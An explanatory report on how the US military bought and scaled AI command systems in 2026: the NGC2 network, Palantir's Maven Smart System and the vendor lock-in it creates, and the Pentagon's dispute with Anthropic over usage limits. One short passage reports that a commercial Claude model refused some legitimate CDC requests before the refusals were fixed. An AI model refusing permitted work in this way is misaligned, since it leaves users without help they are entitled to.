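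The Army also made its choice a month before the test it called the "culminating event". For the test, in late July, about 10,000 soldiers from the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 against a dedicated opposing force in the Mojave Desert for ten days. More than 100 assessors recorded the results, according to the U.S. Army's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*.

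DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026), based on four days at the exercise and dozens of interviews, reports that soldiers in the field liked the live location tracking and some of the AI applications. But equipment overheated, connections failed fairly often, and some applications left out data that soldiers needed. Soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in ice water, and some kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their new tablets.

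General Christopher LaNeve, the acting Army chief of staff, said the Army would "walk away" from anything that did not perform as advertised. The threat is believable for individual products. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control purchases, said the Army might drop redundant applications and poor hardware, so the desert test could still affect which radios and applications it bought. But the four-layer design would go to more units, and by the time of the test the Army had already chosen between Anduril and Lockheed to lead its data layer.

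### The program in late 2026

The Army declared the prototyping finished on July 29 and called NGC2 "ready to scale", though the commander of the 4th Infantry Division described it as "functional but not optimized" in U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The announcement says NGC2 lets units strike more targets in less time, but gives no figures for that or for the accuracy of the system's AI programs.

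In September the Army began giving the transport and infrastructure layers to III Armored Corps in Texas. Lawrence (2026) reports in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that soldiers there hand in their old network equipment, of a type the Army first fielded in 2004, as they receive the new. That saves them from maintaining two networks, but it also makes it harder to fall back on the old one. Lawrence does not say whether the new equipment includes any of the models that overheated in July.

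I Corps, which commands Army units across the Pacific, is due to get all four layers. In October Anduril announced a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion to expand the data layer, starting with I Corps. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that $162.8 million of that, about 9 percent, is for the base period. The article doesn't say whether the contract is an order under the enterprise agreement, a follow-on to the prototype OTA or something else. The Army told the reporter it had nothing to add.

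It is less clear how fast the rest will follow. The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but Army Secretary Dan Driscoll has said he wants it done in two or three years. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) concluded that the Army needs better schedule and cost information before it expands the network. The Army had no full estimate of NGC2's lifetime cost and no detailed schedule of which units would get what, MeriTalk reports. The commander of I Corps told reporters in October that the pace depended on resources he did not control.

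Even the annual budget is unclear. GAO identified about $3.3 billion in the Army's request for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, Axios and DefenseScoop report about $4 billion, while Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, gives $904 million for research, development and scaling. The smaller figure may exclude equipment that the larger one includes, but the articles do not explain the difference.

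Congress has put some pressure on the program through its funding, as it did with IVAS. The defense authorization bill for fiscal 2026 withheld half of NGC2's money until the Army secretary submitted a report. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the bill as requiring the Army's "detailed funding plans for current and new procurements". Those are easier to provide than proof that the system worked, which is how the newspaper described the requirement. The newspaper also reported that Congress wanted the system to earn a demanding encryption certification from the National Security Agency.

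### When the faults appeared and what the Army could still change

| | IVAS | NGC2 |
|---|---|---|
| What exposed the faults | An operational test in May and June 2022 | A security review in September 2025, then a desert exercise in July 2026 |
| Commitments by then | A production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion, with about 5,000 headsets on order | At the time of the memo, a prototype agreement of about $100 million and a new award to Lockheed; by the desert exercise, the choice of Anduril's data layer for the whole network |
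| Alternatives at that point | No rival headset under contract, but soldiers still had their old goggles | Lockheed's team at the time of the memo; after June 2026, no separate data layer in development for the whole Army |
| What happened to the supplier | Microsoft redesigned the headset, then handed the program to Anduril | Anduril kept its role and won a larger one |

The IVAS decision was less final than the ceilings make it look, because the Army could stop ordering headsets and Congress could refuse to pay for them. NGC2 had cost far less when Chiulli wrote the memo, but it may be harder to replace because other products connect to it. More than 60 companies contribute software or equipment. If the Army replaced the data layer, many of them might have to rebuild their connections, and soldiers in every equipped unit might need retraining.

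The Army saw this danger early. In December 2025, Welch said a major aim of the design was to avoid "vendor lock". He also said the Army would not keep multiple versions of NGC2. The Army can do both only if it can replace the supplier of the version it keeps.

The Army does have a choice of applications. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in October the Army divided $93.6 million among nine companies that are building them. *Air Books $200M DOW Contract for Army NGC2 Software Delivery* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Air, formerly Govini, won a contract worth up to $200 million for supply-planning software. Anduril argues that its data layer makes this variety possible because the Army can add a new sensor or program without rebuilding everything beneath it. It also says that no single supplier should control every part of the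 system.

This is a good argument about applications, but it does not apply to the data layer. As with Ada, the Army could end up relying on the few companies that support its standard. How much it relies on them will depend partly on data rights, including whether a rival may use the connections other companies have built to Lattice. The Army did not mention those rights in its June announcement.

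### Does finding faults mean that prototyping works?

Defenders of rapid prototyping would say that both cases show that the method works. Early versions are supposed to have faults, and it is better for soldiers to find them in Colorado or the Mojave than in a war. An early version of NGC2's tablet software, for example, made troops repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. After commanders complained, the companies changed it so that soldiers could log in once. The security memo came when the project was seven weeks old, and most of the repairs took days or weeks, according to Garciga. Under a slower process, the Army might have written the password rule into a specification and discovered the problem years later.

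The memo also shows that at least one check worked as intended. NGC2 still needed a security authorization under the OTA, and Chiulli used the review to write a blunt assessment. But he only had to judge the system's security, not whether it helped commanders make better decisions. A different official might also have written a gentler memo or none at all.

IVAS is a harder case for the defenders, because the Army signed the production agreement before the test that showed whether soldiers could fight with the headset on. Still, an ordinary major program might not have gone much better, since it can also buy a first batch before operational testing ends. The Army's first order, about 4 percent of the planned maximum, was smaller than many such batches. The more serious mistake was signing without deciding how many soldiers had to find the headset acceptable, which an office could do on any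 procurement route.

Finding a fault is most useful while the buyer can still act on it. In September 2025 the Army could have paused Anduril's work and relied more on Lockheed's. It kept both teams, which gave it nine more months to compare them. By choosing in June, it gave up the chance to see how both data layers performed in the July exercise. If it had waited, the Army would have had to pay for two designs for longer and delay I Corps, and Driscoll has said the biggest risk is going too slowly. Still, the exercise was only a month away, and the two teams were already working.

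Independent testers may also see less of NGC2 than they saw of IVAS. The table of contents of DOT&E's fiscal 2025 annual report lists IVAS among the Army's programs but not NGC2. The omission is unsurprising because the fiscal year ended less than three months after Anduril's first award. By the next report, the Army will have chosen a data layer, declared the system ready and begun to deliver it. If NGC2 is missing again, the public evidence that it works will come mostly from the Army, its suppliers and the reporters they invited to see it in the desert.

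## Maven Smart System: from experiment to program of record

The Army chose a common data layer for NGC2 less than a year after its first prototype award. The Pentagon took much longer to settle on the Maven Smart System (MSS), its main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. Soldiers first tried MSS in 2020, and the Pentagon ordered that it become a program of record in March 2026. By then every combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Each combatant command runs US military operations in a region, such as the Middle East, or a field, such as transport.

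Palantir, the data-analysis company that also supplies part of NGC2, builds MSS. The platform puts drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how an officer can use MSS to plan a strike. An AI model finds a possible target in a video feed and draws a yellow box around it. The officer selects it and compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, then can order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, help users query the data.

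### From drone video to a targeting platform

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. CSIS illustrates the problem by citing an executive at the commercial satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Maven's first task was to label drone video automatically so analysts knew where to look.

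Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested the work. Palantir joined soon afterward. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System* traces the platform to late 2020, when the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise.

Around 2022 the Pentagon divided the project. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial images, took over the computer-vision models that find objects in pictures. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office paid for the MSS licenses and managed the platform's text functions.

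News reports often call both parts "Maven", which makes the history hard to follow. The geospatial agency's part became a program of record in 2023, according to a Palantir press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*. The 2026 order concerns MSS, the platform that displays the results of the agency's models, among much else.

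### Early contracts without clear requirements

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an in-depth review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, provides the best official evidence on how the Pentagon bought Maven. It covers the geospatial agency's computer-vision program, so its findings may not apply to Palantir's platform.

Officials told the auditors that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements, to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. They later found that they could not hold vendors accountable for the weekly deliveries that the work depended on. If a contract asks for a model that finds trucks but does not say how many it must find, the agency has little basis for refusing to pay when the model misses half of them. The officials have since added requirements for model performance and planned to include them before awarding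 follow-on contracts.

The staff also had trouble with data rights. Before signing a contract, they needed to decide which rights would let other companies compete later. For example, a rival could train a replacement model much more easily if the government had the right to give it the images the first company had labeled. The program held a two-day meeting of lawyers, contracting staff and program officials to work out suitable terms. Later contracts had more specific terms on data ownership, but officials still wanted more training on the subject.

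The program did some things well. It gave several AI companies relatively small contracts and tested their products before making larger purchases, so it had alternatives to compare. It also studied its costs over time to prepare a full estimate that included upkeep.

Other offices may not benefit from what the geospatial agency learned. GAO found that Pentagon policy did not require officials to record lessons from AI purchases. GAO recommended adding that requirement, and the Pentagon agreed. The need was immediate because the Pentagon had ordered the geospatial agency to hand its MSS responsibilities to the AI office a month before GAO's report.

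### The contracts grow

In May 2024 the AI office gave Palantir a five-year contract for MSS worth up to $480 million. Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System* described the award as a move from prototype to production. The first order, for $153 million, was to add to the hundreds of existing software licenses. Palantir executives said the work would initially cover five combatant commands.

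The contract set a maximum value and let the Pentagon decide how much to order. A year later the Pentagon raised the maximum to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, citing future demand.

Meanwhile, the Army was buying other Palantir products through separate deals. On July 31, 2025, it merged 75 contracts into one enterprise agreement: 15 prime contracts held by Palantir or another company, and 60 related contracts. According to the U.S. Army (2025), the agreement lasts up to ten years and lets the Army and other Pentagon agencies buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's commercial products. The Army has not promised to spend any particular amount.

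With the merger, the Army gets discounts that increase with volume and no longer pays fees to resellers. It can also negotiate with Palantir as one large customer instead of having each office make its own deal.

But a single agreement may also give offices fewer reasons to look elsewhere. When a separate contract ends, the office has to decide what to do next, and a rival can offer an alternative. Under the enterprise agreement, any office in the Pentagon can order more Palantir software at a price the Army has already negotiated. The Army says it will keep assessing its requirements and promoting competition. It has since signed a similar agreement with Anduril, so Palantir is not the only company with this advantage.

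### What the March 2026 memo changes

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. His four-page memo gave officials almost two dozen tasks. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, based on a copy of the memo, describes the main ones.

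| | Before the memo | Under the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The AI office paid for licenses | A dedicated budget line and a place in the five-year defense plan |
| Responsible office | The AI office and the geospatial agency shared the work | An MSS program office within the AI office |
| Security authorization | The geospatial agency | The office of the under secretary for research and engineering |
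| Orders | The existing MSS contracts | The Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir |

The budget line has the most effect on how long MSS is likely to last. An office that pays for software from its operating budget has to find the money again each year, while a program of record stays in the five-year plan unless someone removes it. Virginia Burger, an analyst at POGO, told DefenseScoop that MSS was now "in as permanent a position as a program can get" within the department.

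Congress still has to approve the money each year and can refuse, as it did with the Army's headset. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion to expand access to MSS. That one-year request exceeds the nearly $1.3 billion maximum on Palantir's contract through 2029, although some of the money may go to other things. CSIS's figure of $2.3 billion also includes the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management system.

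The new ordering route could also extend the relationship. The MSS contract was due to run until 2029, but the Army's agreement can last until 2035.

Program-of-record status is also a signal for the military services to plan for training and maintenance. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that this was the main reason for the change. Although people already used MSS, she said, the services had not set up formal training for it or given it enough computing power, because they normally begin such work only when a system becomes a program of record.

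The change in security authority is harder to assess. An official in the research and engineering office will now decide whether the risk of running MSS is acceptable, but the MSS program director also works in that office, according to DefenseScoop's sources. The geospatial agency similarly helped run MSS and authorized it. The official who wrote the critical security memo on NGC2 worked for the Army's chief information officer. An official in the same organization as the program may find it harder to write such a memo.

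### No public sign that the transition is complete

The Pentagon does not seem to have announced that MSS met the September deadline. In early August, with less than two months left, the Pentagon was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options", according to an official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). The new director, Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, had only recently started. Earlier in the year, officials had considered a larger program office that would combine MSS with another data system.

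Two senior officials discussed MSS at a conference on September 22, eight days before the deadline. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports their remarks and repeats Feinberg's order, but does not say that the Pentagon had carried it out.

A new licensing agreement for the Marine Corps took effect on October 1, the first day of the fiscal year. The agreement shows that the Pentagon was still expanding MSS, but not which budget line or contract paid for it. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon, the Marines and Palantir did not immediately answer questions about the contract.

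A delay would not necessarily violate the order, because Feinberg's memo let the research and engineering office change the schedule if any task would disrupt the delivery of MSS to troops. The Pentagon may also have finished the transition without announcing it. It has declined to answer many questions about the transition, citing operational security. The lack of an announcement has had little visible effect on users, whose numbers kept growing throughout.

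### What the public knows about testing

Feinberg wrote that program-of-record status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". But the status does not guarantee an independent operational test, especially if MSS uses the software acquisition pathway, though DOT&E could still choose to oversee the program.

DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2025 has no entry for MSS. The report covers the year before Feinberg's memo, so it cannot show whether he kept his promise. The missing entry also does not rule out some oversight, since DOT&E does not write about every program on its list each year.

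However, the report does have an entry for the Command Post Computing Environment, an older Army system. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, from the U.S. Army, says that MSS automates tasks soldiers used to do with systems like that one. Those tasks may therefore be moving from a system that independent testers have publicly reported on to one that they have not.

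Congress could ask for such a report without changing the general rules. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E sent Senate appropriators two reports on the Joint Fires Network, which the Pentagon groups with MSS in its budget.

The strongest published evidence of performance comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that the XVIII Airborne Corps, with about 20 people choosing targets, matched a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war, which the assessment called the most efficient in US military history.

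This would be a large reduction in staff, even if the exercise was much easier than the war. But it mainly measures how quickly a small team can process targets. Commanders also need to know how often the software mislabels objects and how often users notice.

Figures from the 2026 war with Iran also don't show how many targets were correct. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said that MSS helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or more than 340 a day. CSIS reports that US forces struck over 1,000 in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before MSS. A faster system could help a careful team check more targets, or it could leave a busy team less time to check each one.

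A security review would not answer these questions either. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the rushed transition had probably left security flaws in the system, but the official was guessing and did not identify any. The geospatial agency was responsible for authorizing MSS before the memo, so the system had some review. The Pentagon has not published enough for outsiders to judge how well MSS works.

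### Growth through daily use

The number of MSS users has increased about fivefold in 16 months, based on figures from CSIS and Harper.

| Date | Reported users |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 |

The number of users rose about two and a half times in the eight months to January, then roughly doubled in the next eight. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, linked the latest increase to the Iran war, saying that commands want to sign up once they see what the system can do. But growth was at least as fast before the war, so neither the war nor the March memo is needed to explain why MSS was spreading, although both may have kept it going.

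These figures may overstate how many people depend on MSS, since the reports don't say whether a "user" works with it every day or simply has an account. The Marine Corps was more specific, reporting that about 5,500 Marines used the system during one month in the summer of 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

The Marine Corps went from a limited rollout of MSS to using it in routine work. In August 2025 it gave dozens of units access, only on a network for secret information. In 2026 an MSS application replaced its manual process for filing situation reports, the regular updates units send to headquarters. Since October, all Marine commands have been able to get accounts on any network they are allowed to use. Each command is supposed to appoint someone to lead the work.

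A Marine who has no interest in AI targeting may now need MSS to file a report. That makes the system harder to remove, because a replacement would have to handle reporting as well as targeting.

Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes Stanley as saying that the platform replaced "six, eight, ten" data analysis systems. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that the Pentagon is also finding uses for it in logistics, supply chains, troop readiness and budgeting. Each of these uses brings in people who had no part in the decision to buy a targeting system.

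Training adds to the dependence. In February 2026 the Army held a week of classes for instructors, who would then introduce MSS at its schools, including the college for mid-career officers. The official in charge of the training plan said the Army was fielding the system so fast that it needed to deliver training as quickly as possible. Prompt training is good for safety, because untrained users are more likely to misread the software or trust it too much. But it also means many officers will learn to plan operations with Palantir's product, and the Army would have to retrain them if it switched.

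### What it would take to leave

The Marine Corps describes MSS as "government-owned, contractor-operated" commercial software that contains data and interfaces belonging to the Defense Department. If the Pentagon can export that data in a form other software can read, a new supplier could start with years of military records.

It is less clear what "government-owned" means for the software itself. Stanley has called MSS "Palantir's software-as-a-service product", and according to company documents that CSIS reviewed, the platform runs on Palantir's own technology. This could be consistent with government ownership if the government owns the data and some custom parts but licenses the underlying software. Then the Pentagon could keep its records after leaving Palantir, but might not be able to keep running the programs that organize them.

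A supplier replacing MSS would also have to connect its product to many of the system's data sources, rebuild tools such as the Marines' reporting application and get security approval on several classified networks. In 2024 the version of MSS at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS, and the number has grown since. Commands would probably have to run the old and new systems together for a while, perhaps during a war.

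Federal offices faced the same kinds of costs with mainframes, but the Pentagon has apparently not published an estimate for MSS. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much better a rival would have to be to justify switching.

Palantir has shown that MSS can take in data from other companies' AI models and drone sensors, so the Pentagon can replace a model that finds tanks without replacing the platform. But as with NGC2, competition among the products that plug into a platform does not create competition for the platform itself.

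Dependence on MSS may also vary between commands. Transportation Command told DefenseScoop that MSS was one of several tools it used, so the command might cope fairly well without it. Central Command has used MSS heavily in combat and would find it much harder to switch.

Future plans could further raise the cost of replacing MSS. Feinberg asked officials to consider placing it permanently in an office that would run the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the key question was whether Palantir would try to make MSS the main platform on which everything else in that effort would run. "That would lock them in for a decade," the official said. The same official supported having one accountable manager, so the objection was to relying on a single platform.

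### The August memo

On August 4, 2026, Feinberg signed another memo, titled "Funding Palantir". In it, he told officials to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services through March 2027 and to look for more money to cover them through the end of 2028.

The memo did not say that the money was for MSS. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* reports that the memo named neither the products nor the source of the money. The memo praised Palantir's work on the defense industry, including software that helps the Pentagon understand delays in making and maintaining important munitions. Two people told DefenseScoop that the idea came from Business Operators for National Defense, a program that places private-sector executives in the Pentagon to speed up weapons production.

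Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* points out that the memo gave none of the usual reasons for a sole-source award, such as urgency or the lack of another supplier. That does not prove the Pentagon broke the rules, because the memo was an instruction to find money, and a contracting officer could write the justification later. Offices that order through the Army's enterprise agreement may not need a new justification, because the contract already exists.

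An unnamed Pentagon official said that such memos were standard practice and that the department had issued similar ones for a wide range of companies, but declined to name any. That defense may still be sound, since a shortage of munitions is a serious problem and Palantir's software may already have the necessary data. But a senior official chose the supplier and told other offices to find the money, whereas an office normally identifies a need before looking for a supplier.

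Defense One reports that Palantir has received $3.2 billion in federal contract commitments since 2024, about half of it without competition. The noncompetitive share for the whole government was 35 percent in fiscal 2025. The comparison is rough because agencies often renew software licenses with the same supplier, so a software company might have a high noncompetitive share even without special treatment.

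Burger, the POGO analyst, has called for closer attention to the ties between Palantir's leaders and the Trump administration, including chairman Peter Thiel's closeness to the vice president. Those ties could have influenced recent decisions, though there is no direct evidence that they did. They cannot explain the whole history of MSS, because the Biden administration moved it into production in 2024.

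### The case for Palantir

The simplest explanation for MSS's growth is that it is useful. Probasco told DefenseScoop she thought Maven was growing "because people like it". Before MSS, according to CSIS, analysts might have to compare information from several unconnected systems, sometimes on paper printouts from different rooms. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. An officer who remembers working that way could prefer MSS even if switching to another system were easy.

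Probasco also argued that MSS succeeded because it had very little structure around it, and that it would not have grown as much if it had become a program of record early on. She worries that becoming one now could slow its improvement. If she is right, stricter rules in 2020 might have kept the Pentagon from depending on Palantir, but partly by preventing the Pentagon from getting a good product.

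That is a real drawback, but the Pentagon did not have to delay testing until MSS was widely used. The geospatial agency tried several vendors under small contracts and learned to put performance requirements in later ones. Independent testers could have done something similar with MSS after 2024, when it moved into production and had far fewer users than it does now.

Officials who praise MSS have reasons to do so, and many have built their work around it, but praise from early adopters is more convincing than praise from recent ones. The XVIII Airborne Corps began using MSS when it had other tools and little invested in this one, so switching costs can't explain its choice. They better explain why a command would stay today, after moving its data and training its staff.

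Palantir also had to challenge the procurement system in court before benefiting from it. In 2016 the Army was planning to pay a contractor to develop the next version of the Army's intelligence system. Palantir sued because it believed its existing commercial product could do the job. A 1994 law requires agencies to find out whether commercial products can meet their needs before they pay for something new.

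The Court of Federal Claims ruled for Palantir that year, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2018 in *Palantir USG v. United States*. The courts required the Army to consider commercial products properly, but not to buy Palantir's software. The Army had been about to spend more on a system it already had without seriously checking whether something better was for sale. In that case, the law helped Palantir challenge a government buyer's attachment to its existing system.

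A company that wants to replace MSS could use the same law, but it would need a purchase to challenge. Palantir had one in 2016 because the Army had announced a new contract. If offices keep ordering MSS through the enterprise agreement, a rival might not get a similar chance until that agreement ends, which could be as late as 2035.

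## Frontier models at the Pentagon: the 2025 agreements and the Anthropic dispute

After a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use its language model, Claude, the Pentagon told its offices to remove the company's products from all their systems within 180 days. The Pentagon therefore had to replace Claude in the Maven Smart System in 2026 while keeping the platform itself. Governments rarely leave an AI supplier so abruptly, so this case is an unusually direct test of lock-in.

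### Four agreements, one model on classified networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed prototype OTAs with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems). Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, and *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) gives the term as two years. CDAO (2025) announced that the companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question at a time. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

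Claude had reached the military earlier by another route. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account and sets out facts neither side disputed. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon had vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects.

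*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were the first on classified military networks. A competitor that signed an agreement in July 2025 still needed clearances, security approvals and a classified platform to host its model. Anthropic already had all three, so the July agreement can't explain most of the military's dependence on Claude. That dependence began when Anthropic's partners built Claude into software the Pentagon was already using.

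### A supplier's terms as a safety standard

A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its model. Once a customer accepts the policy as part of a contract, it works as a safety standard, even if no law or regulation sets the same limits.

By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military partners allowed more uses than its commercial policy, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

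Suppose an intelligence unit wants Claude to combine commercially available records on millions of Americans. If no statute or directive forbids the project, Anthropic's usage policy may be the only rule against it.

Anthropic had no practical way to enforce its policy, so the policy worked only if the Pentagon and its contractors chose to follow it. The court called it "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov had a tool that scored prompts for risk, but the tool could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

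Unlike a usage policy, training can make the model itself refuse a request. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. Users notice a refusal immediately, but they may never hear from the supplier if they break a usage policy.

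| | Federal law | Pentagon policy | Supplier's usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | Congress | The Pentagon or the president | The supplier, if the buyer agrees |
| What it covers | Whatever the law specifies, for every supplier | The Pentagon's own activities, for every supplier | One supplier's product |
| How the Pentagon can escape it | Persuade Congress to change the law | Issue a new policy or a waiver | Renegotiate, or use another product |
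| Who can enforce it | Courts and Congress | The Pentagon's own officials | The supplier, if it learns of a breach |

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, illustrates the middle column. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The government could rewrite that standard without asking any supplier, whereas it needed Anthropic's consent to change the company's limits.

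### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes it and two other memoranda as a coordinated push for "wartime speed". The strategy gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In a passage quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, it also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". According to Defense One (2026), this meant that AI would have to meet only the legal standard for the use of force in general, not a special, higher one.

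The strategy also tried to speed up deployment. It told the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for new models to reach users within 30 days of public release. It created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly. The board can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery (GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*).

Because of the exception for statutes, the board can't waive the operational tests that the law requires for major defense programs, but a language model bought through a prototype OTA will rarely count as such a program. The board can waive tests that only Pentagon or service policy requires.

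The 30-day target also puts time pressure on testers. Before each new version of Claude went into use, cloud companies and the Pentagon tested its security and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Testers who find a problem in the fourth week now have to choose between missing the deadline and approving a model they don't fully understand. Keeping an out-of-date model has drawbacks too, since a newer one may make fewer mistakes or resist attacks better.

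The strategy added a test for ideological slant while making other checks easier to skip. It gave the CDAO 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a main criterion for buying models. A critic quoted by the R Street Institute called that deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem.

### From negotiation to exclusion

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes wider tension that quarter between the Pentagon and AI developers over intellectual property and who decides how a system may be used.

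Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Chief executive Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

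The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for either purpose, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who would have the final say.

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that they would never hold "veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

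Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and forbade every military contractor to do any business with the company. The formal determination, dated March 3, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from procurements for national security systems. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer set the 180-day deadline for removal.

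Croxton (2026) writes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that officials have more often used the "supply-chain risk" label for companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments. Michael was still negotiating on March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal notice. He emailed Amodei that day about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

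OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he shared Anthropic's red lines. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's protections as "safety theater". Toh and Mullins write that the Pentagon's agreements with other AI firms appear to give it more control over how it uses their models.

OpenAI and other competitors quietly lobbied the Pentagon to withdraw Anthropic's designation, according to Circlo, a website that seems to be summarizing a Reuters report. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Even a supplier that gains business from a rival's exclusion might worry that the government could treat it the same way.

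### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues from democratic control of the military: elected officials and their appointees decide how the country fights, within the law, and a company has no such mandate. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the department said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command".

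Vendor restrictions may also be impractical in combat. Michael stated in a court filing that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. A commander could hardly wait for such a call during an attack. More suppliers would make the problem worse, because an officer using four companies' models might have to remember four sets of rules. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company can criticize the government or decline its business, but creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on.

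Anthropic replied that its limits concerned broad categories of use and gave it no role in particular operations. Amodei wrote that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. Similarly, a manufacturer can refuse to certify an engine for a purpose it considers dangerous, and the customer can buy a different one. The Pentagon had worked under these limits for about two years while praising the product. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

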